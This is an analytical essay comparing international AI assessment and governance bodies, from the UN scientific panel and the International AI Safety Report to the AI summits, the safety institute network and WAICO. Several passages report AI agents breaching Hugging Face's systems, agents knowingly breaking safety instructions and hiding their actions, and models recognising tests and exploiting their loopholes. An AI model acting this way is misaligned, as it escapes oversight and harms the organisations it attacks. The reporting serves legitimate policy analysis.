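A government that receives a report of an AI incident needs somebody to judge what it means. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). International scientific assessments can partly fill this gap, because experts review the published evidence for many governments at once and tell them what it shows and where researchers disagree.

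The best-known scientific assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988. AI now has two counterparts. The International AI Safety Report began with a few dozen mostly rich countries, while the UN panel answers to the whole General Assembly. Comparing them is a useful way to test for drawbacks of wide membership, but an imperfect one, because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

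| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer authors | A chair, over 100 experts, and advisers from more than 30 countries | 40 experts from 37 countries |
| Selection | Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and elected scientists choose among them | The chair's team recruits writers, and governments nominate advisers | Open call, then a list from the Secretary-General, then a vote in the General Assembly |
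| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Months from mandate to first report | About 21 | 6 (interim), 15 (full) | 10 (preliminary) |

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

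IPCC authors review existing research and do no new research for the reports. Each main report has long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates review the summary line by line with the authors present, and a sentence is approved only if no government maintains an objection. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing them.

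*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) puts the usual IPCC cycle at five to seven years. The latest complete cycle took longer, running 89 months from October 2015 to the final synthesis in March 2023. The volume on physical science came out in August 2021. Drafting and review took far more of this time than government approval. IPCC authors spent years writing drafts and answering tens of thousands of review comments, while governments' line-by-line session on the physical science volume lasted two weeks. In December 2015, governments requested a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and they received it, with an approved summary, 34 months later.

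There is better evidence that approval changes what the summaries contain. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence that attributed climate change partly to humans, and delegates settled on a "discernible" human influence instead of an "appreciable" one. Some fast-growing economies disliked charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, and governments removed the charts in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted about three-quarters of the text on that subject. The material remained in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

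Such heavy cuts seem to be unusual. In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries and found that the revisions generally made the text longer. The longer summaries were not necessarily stronger, since qualifications also add words.

Pouget and colleagues also mention the criticism that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. Sea level is a common example. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012 that it had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimate was 2.0. But the IPCC's estimate came from the scientists' models, so the scientists' own caution is a more likely cause than political compromise.

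Line-by-line approval therefore seems most damaging to statements about who is responsible for a problem. This would seriously weaken an AI assessment, because much of what governments need to know concerns a few companies in the United States and China, and either government could delay approval of a sentence about its own companies.

In return, governments get a text that is hard to disown, although some have done so. Two months after approving the summary on 1.5°C, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate meeting "welcome" the report. The IPCC's effect on the climate is harder to judge. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on the UN climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising.

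### A chair with the final word

The International AI Safety Report avoids this bargaining because one scientist, Yoshua Bengio, decides the text. The UK government commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Pouget and colleagues note that the UK set the procedures alone and gave Bengio full editorial control.

Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the panel's members for the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed in all. Advisers comment on drafts and can record a dissent, but they cannot block anything. Ireland's representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The objection became a short note in the report, which appeared on time. At the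 IPCC, one government's objection of this kind could have kept delegates negotiating for days.

Bengio's team published the interim edition in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The team stopped writing the full edition on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved much better results on tests of reasoning and programming, and Bengio added a chair's note about them before publication. If dozens of governments had needed to agree on the note, they would have struggled to do so in a month.

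An annual report still left long gaps, so the team issued two short updates in autumn 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that when Bengio was asked what had changed since 2025, he pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents.

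The arrangement is fast, but governments are less committed to the report because none of them has approved its findings. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. The chair's control allowed the report to be published anyway, but without the support of the country with the most frontier developers.

Pouget and colleagues also criticize the early editions for covering only risks and only general-purpose AI. This makes them less useful to the many governments that put capacity building first.

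### Forty members and a contested vote

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC in September 2024, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. Member states accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue.

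The resolution left out the IPCC's best-known feature, government approval of the text. Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review their findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The resolution excludes military AI from their work.

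The UN accepted applications to its AI panel for five weeks in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, chosen for their expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions, sexes and levels of development. No more than two members could share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that governing AI was not the UN's role, but two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

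Sorting the members by nationality into the UN's regional groups gives the following balance.

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |

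Western countries' share of the panel's members is more than twice their share of states, but every region has at least three members. The panel is somewhat less geographically spread than its members' nationalities suggest. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Choosing such people is one way to combine regional balance with technical expertise, but it does less to bring in local knowledge, such as how AI works in a Senegalese clinic.

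The panel depends on voluntary support, and credits Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, with making its work possible. Because it has so few donors, losing one could greatly affect its work.

### What the panel reported

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, named three main findings at the launch: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and nobody can guarantee control.

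The preliminary report cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, as evidence for the finding on pace. The best score on the test rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. For the finding on concentration, the report cites the American and Chinese lead in computing power. On control, it concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases where they have not are accumulating.

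Much of the report is about other subjects, including medicine, farming, jobs, elections and children's safety. The panel's wide membership probably helped it cover them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This finding concerns both safety and access, and members such as Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda, who work on technology for African languages, are well placed to assess it.

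Both co-chairs insist that the panel makes no recommendations, and Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise its work. But the text calls a move from policing content to regulating the systems behind it the "most urgent governance shift required", and describes a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". Governments would probably have removed both phrases if they had been required to approve each line.

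On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's argument that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to the brief, all three came together in this incident, outside a laboratory.

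The panel gives two explanations. The more ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and let safeguards fall behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better cybersecurity would solve much of the problem if the first explanation were complete, but if the second is also right, agents may learn to plan around safeguards that work today. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

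### Loss of control in the two assessments

Both groups cover loss of control, which makes it a good subject for comparing their technical content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release.

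The UN panel's July report covers the subject in much less depth. Its main paragraph on loss of control says that existing oversight cannot manage the risk, but cites no research. Elsewhere, the report cites a 2015 paper to support its claim that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped. That claim may well be true, but a sceptical government would want newer evidence.

The September brief covers agents in far more detail and defines loss of control more broadly. The panel uses the term when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. A temporary episode could meet that definition, whereas the Safety Report's definition excludes any incident that people eventually end. The two assessments disagree less than their tone suggests, because the panel used a broader definition and knew of an incident that the Safety Report could not have covered.

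### Whether the wider panel was slower or less expert

The UN was slow to set up its panel, but the members wrote their report quickly. Resolution 79/325 came eleven months after the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly took almost six more months to appoint members. They first met on 3 March 2026 and, by Ressa's account, wrote the report in about a month and a half. The process took 21 months from the Compact, compared with six months from Bletchley to the interim Safety Report. Wide membership therefore added more than a year, nearly all of it spent deciding the rules and choosing the people.

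Most of that delay should not recur. The panel produced its brief about two months after the incident, and its next annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. But members serve three-year terms, so the General Assembly will have to make new appointments in 2029, and another contested vote could delay the work.

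The panel also had help that a new body would lack. Its July report cites the 2026 Safety Report in at least seven places, including for the idea that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because firm evidence may come too late to act on. Bengio brought his experience from the earlier project, Heidari had helped write the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, had been senior advisers to it. It is therefore unclear from this case how fast or how well a wide panel would work if a smaller group had not reviewed much of the evidence first.

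The July report's executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives the starting year as 1940 and specifies that the figure applies only to the United States. Mistakes like this are more likely to come from the six-week deadline than from the members' nationalities.

The UN panel probably has less expertise in frontier AI than the Safety Report, mainly because its scope is broader. Its 40 members have to cover subjects ranging from crop forecasts to companion chatbots for teenagers, so only a few can be specialists in controlling advanced systems. The Safety Report can draw on more than twice as many people for a much narrower subject. The UN could add specialists through the working groups that the resolution allows, without giving up regional balance.

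The panel's need for consensus is another possible weakness. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and she described the July report as the minimum they could all accept. Requiring consensus can hide a serious minority view, as it can at the IPCC, even when no government takes part. The Safety Report's chair, by contrast, can publish a judgement that some advisers reject and print their objections. Still, the need for agreement did not prevent the panel from issuing a strong warning about a leading developer in its September brief.

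Pouget and colleagues had advised against this kind of panel. They wanted the UN to follow the IPCC's model and write broad reports with governments over several years, while independent scientists continued a separate annual report on advanced AI. They feared that a scientist-led panel under the UN would dilute the discussion of risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Judging by the brief, their fear of dilution seems exaggerated so far.

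Their concern about legitimacy has more support, since the US government opposed the appointments. But line-by-line approval probably would not have changed its position. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would also leave the IPCC, where it had been able to contest every sentence of the summaries.

### Reviewing evidence and testing models

At the July launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. Bengio repeated that making recommendations was not the panel's role. The panel also could not do such testing itself, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and gives it no access to unreleased models. The Safety Report and the IPCC also rely on evidence produced by others.

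If a developer finished a dangerous model in March and released it in April with a description of its own safety tests, the next Safety Report would probably appear the following February and the UN panel's annual report later that spring. An interim update or a thematic brief could come sooner, but still after the release. These documents could explain the danger and help governments prepare for the next model, but they could not prevent the release of this one.

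Reviewers also cannot control the quality of the evidence. According to the UN panel, even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If a company leaves something out, forty independent scientists can notice the gap but have no way to find out what is missing, and adding forty more from other countries would not help.

Closer links with testers would not solve this unless the rules on sources also changed. The Safety Report's secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests some models before release under its own arrangements with developers. But Pouget and colleagues found that the interim report relied entirely on published sources and had no mechanism for using proprietary or classified data. British officials could therefore learn of a troubling result from a confidential test months before other governments could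 learn of it from the Safety Report.

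## AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

The Safety Report and the British institute that houses its secretariat both date from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU discussed the dangers of frontier AI. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi statement as the Bletchley one, but it was much vaguer about safety. Wider participation may push safety off the agenda, though the comparison alone does not show this.

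### Four summits

| Summit | Endorsing states | Leading AI powers missing | Safety commitments | Development commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU | None | Study frontier risks together; developers to test their systems | General support for capacity building |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | Support for safety institutes; separate promises by 16 companies | Inclusion as a goal beside safety and innovation |
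| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | United States, Britain | General wish for safe and trustworthy AI | A platform for public-interest AI; narrower digital divides |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 | None | Voluntary measures led by industry | Voluntary charter on access to AI; retraining of workers |

Governments at Bletchley agreed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, in the words of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were not only rich countries but also included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as well as China, according to DailyAI's *UK government reveals the AI Safety Summit “Bletchley Declaration”*. But more than 100 civil society organisations called the meeting a closed shop dominated by large technology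 companies, Computer Weekly reported.

Companies made the most specific safety promises of the summit series. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including one from China, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level, while governments set themselves no comparable limit.

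The Paris meeting had a broader agenda and a new name, the AI Action Summit. In a statement for the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had expected a "third Safety Summit" in France. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text, Britain partly because it thought the text dealt too weakly with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

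A year later the United States did sign in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the American signature as a sign that the text suited the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less dismissive and hoped governments would make the voluntary promises binding. Both comments appear in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

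### Other explanations for the change

Four summits are a small sample, and more changed between them than the number of participants. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day. The US safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a turn away from safety, which continued when the institute's consortium of companies and universities also dropped "safety" from its name.

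It is harder to say when Britain's position changed. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to create them by the Paris summit. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. The institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

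American policy explains why the United States stayed out in Paris, but not why the French agenda was so broad. France had settled on a broader summit in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. Its special envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted the meeting to help bridge the digital divide, as the headline of French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* indicates. Developing countries did not have to persuade France to talk about opportunities, because it is a rich country with its own developer of advanced models, Mistral, and had commercial reasons to do so.

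The best evidence for the claim comes from New Delhi, where the Indian government delayed the statement by a day to collect more signatures. A host that wants as many signatures as possible has a reason to keep the text undemanding. But the United States was the country most likely to refuse a demanding text. Like State A in the earlier worked example, it was the reason the text was weak, and the dozens of smaller signatories made little difference.

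### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a better test of wide participation because every UN member could attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower count of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. By either count, it was a much larger gathering of governments than Bletchley.

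António Guterres has since said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because all UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The figure is more plausible as a count of countries left out of the earlier summits and the groups of rich countries.

Wide membership clearly influenced the agenda of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly asked the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) explains. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's wider effects, digital divides and human rights. Governments had ranked capacity building above safety in their written submissions.

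The two ambassadors who chaired the meeting identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks
- gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment
- governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular
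- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet

None of these mentions testing or controlling frontier models. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue aim for a roadmap whose first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Compared with that proposal, the Geneva Dialogue achieved very little on safety.

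At the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities and asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also proposed that companies pledge not to offer children any AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. According to the United Nations transcript, a co-chair argued in the session on safety that the world needs not more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented".

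There may also be more agreement on safety than the chairs' summary suggests. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports on a study launched in Geneva that week, which compared how eight governments (the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) try to reduce AI risks. The study found common ground on measuring frontier models and evaluating them before release. Governments that care most about capacity building may still accept testing, even if they give it a lower priority.

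*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among experts two weeks after the Dialogue. Several thought the UN panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity building into safety. Others found the talks abstract and saw no clear way forward. The United States had sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

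### A safety summit in Barbados

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. A small island state's decision to host the meeting suggests that developing countries are willing to have safety on the agenda. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that concern over AI models hacking into websites had prompted the summit.

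The UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. Military AI was not on the agenda, as was also the case at the Global Dialogue.

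Safety had a broader meaning in Bridgetown than at Bletchley. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Her remarks appear in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. As an example of the gap between countries, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

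Mottley agreed with an interviewer that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank's systems. She also wanted laboratories to provide, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" with which her government could shut off their models in an emergency. The switch would protect Barbados if a system it had bought misbehaved, but it would not protect the bank from an agent running on a computer abroad. A country of fewer than 300,000 people also has little power to dictate terms to a large developer, though Caribbean governments could try to buy together.

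At the summit, Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply them.

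Three days earlier Gill had described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. This makes it easier to accept, but an overseer with no treaty or regulation behind it would have no legal right to enter a laboratory or demand an unreleased model, so developers and their governments could decide how much it saw.

The timetable is also optimistic. Governments needed 17 months just to set up the UN's scientific panel. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

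The hosts published a "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power, and urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Berliner Zeitung notes that the text contains no firm financial commitments. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a capacity-building fund, but the text names no donors.

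Wider participation therefore seems to change what governments mean by safety more than it takes safety off the agenda. Barbados wants to test models under local conditions, respond to attacks and switch off a faulty product. These demands are sensible, but a government could meet all of them without affecting how an American or Chinese company trains its next model.

### Ten institutes and a change of name

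The network of AI safety institutes is a small group of specialists, so it should have kept its focus on safety if wide participation were the main reason safety lost prominence. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. None of the ten countries was from Africa or Latin America (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Government institutes and offices then launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair.

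The network's members at its launch were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The AI Security Institute (2026) listed the same ten after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and there is still none from Latin America. China and India are not members, although India announced its own safety institute in January 2025.

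Development was one of the network's stated aims from the beginning. Its founding statement, ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expresses the hope that a common approach to safety will help countries "at all stages of development" share AI's benefits. The statement also lists inclusion, which means engaging countries at all levels of development, as one of the network's four priorities, alongside research, testing and guidance.

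In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on long-term priorities, with Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

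National politics is a likely cause of the change, because the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names by then. Wider participation cannot explain it, because the network had admitted no new members. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* offers a more innocent explanation, describing the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable methods of measuring both capabilities and risks. This fits the work the members were already doing together.

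### Joint tests

The network ran three joint testing exercises before it changed its name.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers, several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Open-weight and closed models | Agents: data leaks, fraud, cyberattacks |

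The February 2025 exercise benefited most from a varied membership. The testers worked in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers in five categories: privacy violations, non-violent crime, violent crime, intellectual property breaches, and jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safeguards). A second AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

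The safeguards varied by language and kind of harm, and tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The automatic grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others. This is a serious problem for any laboratory that relies on a model to grade tests in dozens of languages, because its figures may be wrong in languages its staff cannot read. The testers also found that prompts need to be adapted to local culture as well as translated. They would learn little, for example, about how a model handles a mobile money scam in Nairobi by testing it on a fraud scenario about American tax refunds.

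The test used too few prompts to rank the languages precisely. If the testers divided 6,000 prompts equally among the nine languages other than English and the five kinds of harm, each combination would have about 133 prompts. If a model answered 90% of those safely, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a small gap between Korean and Malay on one kind of harm could easily be due to chance.

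Kenya took part in this exercise and the one on agents. It is the only member with Kiswahili as a national language, so it could supply knowledge that the leading AI countries mostly lack. The UN's scientific panel later gave similar reasons for testing in local languages. Supplying such knowledge requires people who know the language and its users, and much less computing power than building a model. Kenya's contribution is a good argument for admitting more countries to a technical body, at least for this kind of test.

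In July 2025 the testers gave AI agents tasks from public tests and looked for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. Agents are difficult to compare because they take many steps, and one laboratory may allow more attempts or better tools than another. An international body needs common methods to know whether two countries' results mean the same thing, although having those methods does not establish whether next month's model is safe.

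### Who can test a model before its release

A country's access to unreleased models depends on agreements between individual governments and developers, not on membership in the network. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release. Britain has its own arrangements. According to the ITU, the American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to run joint exercises and share test data. Later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

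In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while CAISI's parent agency only advises. It is unclear whether CAISI's testers will benefit. The order does not give foreign governments a right to see what American officials find.

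Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. This legal power is stronger than a voluntary agreement, but it is mainly useful once a company offers the model in Europe. Kenya has neither a large market nor a leading developer. Its membership in the network gives it a valuable part in designing tests, but the joint exercises used models that were already public.

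Even access to released models is uncertain. According to Tanner and colleagues, many governments that joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, want reassurance that they can keep using American frontier models. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June worried them.

A country without an institute can read published test results and use the free testing software that the British institute released in 2024. It can also download open-weight models and test them itself, if it has the staff and computers. The UN's capacity-building network could help. It had 27 centres in five regions by November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A Barbadian regulator could, for example, test whether an open-weight model gives dangerous medical advice in the local creole. But if American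 testers found a serious flaw in an unreleased model, the regulator would learn of it only if the developer or the US government chose to share the result.

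## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China and most developing countries do not belong to the network of AI institutes. In July 2026 China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in 2020, also has some claim to being the first, although it had no founding treaty.

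### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Governments signed the founding agreement less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, whereas the IAEA's founders took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a signed Statute. No country had formally announced that it would join WAICO until the day of the signing, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece. Governments can agree quickly when a text requires very little of them, as this one does.

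The table follows the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that monitors standard-setting in China, counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
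| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 states, and a 38th had signed by November. None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the EU. India is not among them either, although it belongs to the BRICS group with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. It had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in February. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference that followed the signing, but Thailand is not on the list.

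SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 states account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on recent population figures, their share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

A state that signs a treaty is not usually bound by it until its government or parliament approves it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. China was the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. On 18 November the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of members.

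It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November but gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two. Treaties with many members usually take effect only after a set number of members have ratified them, and two approvals out of 38 would be a low threshold. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that China was still preparing WAICO for full operation.

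### Who would make decisions

Any state may join WAICO. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, as SESEC explains. The Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. It can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could probably add a group on safety testing without renegotiating the treaty. That would be much easier than enlarging the IAEA's Board has been.

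The summaries by SESEC and by China's foreign ministry do not cover how the Council votes or how members share the costs, both of which matter a great deal for China's influence. If the Council needs consensus, any member, such as Lesotho, could stop China from turning its technical standards into WAICO's, but could also block a safety rule. If a majority is enough and each state has one vote, the other members could outvote China, the host. China could still strongly influence the organisation if it depended on Chinese money.

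WAICO's founders promise to support the UN's work, but the organization is outside the UN system. It therefore does not need the General Assembly to approve its budget or appointments, and can avoid a contested vote like the one the UN's scientific panel faced.

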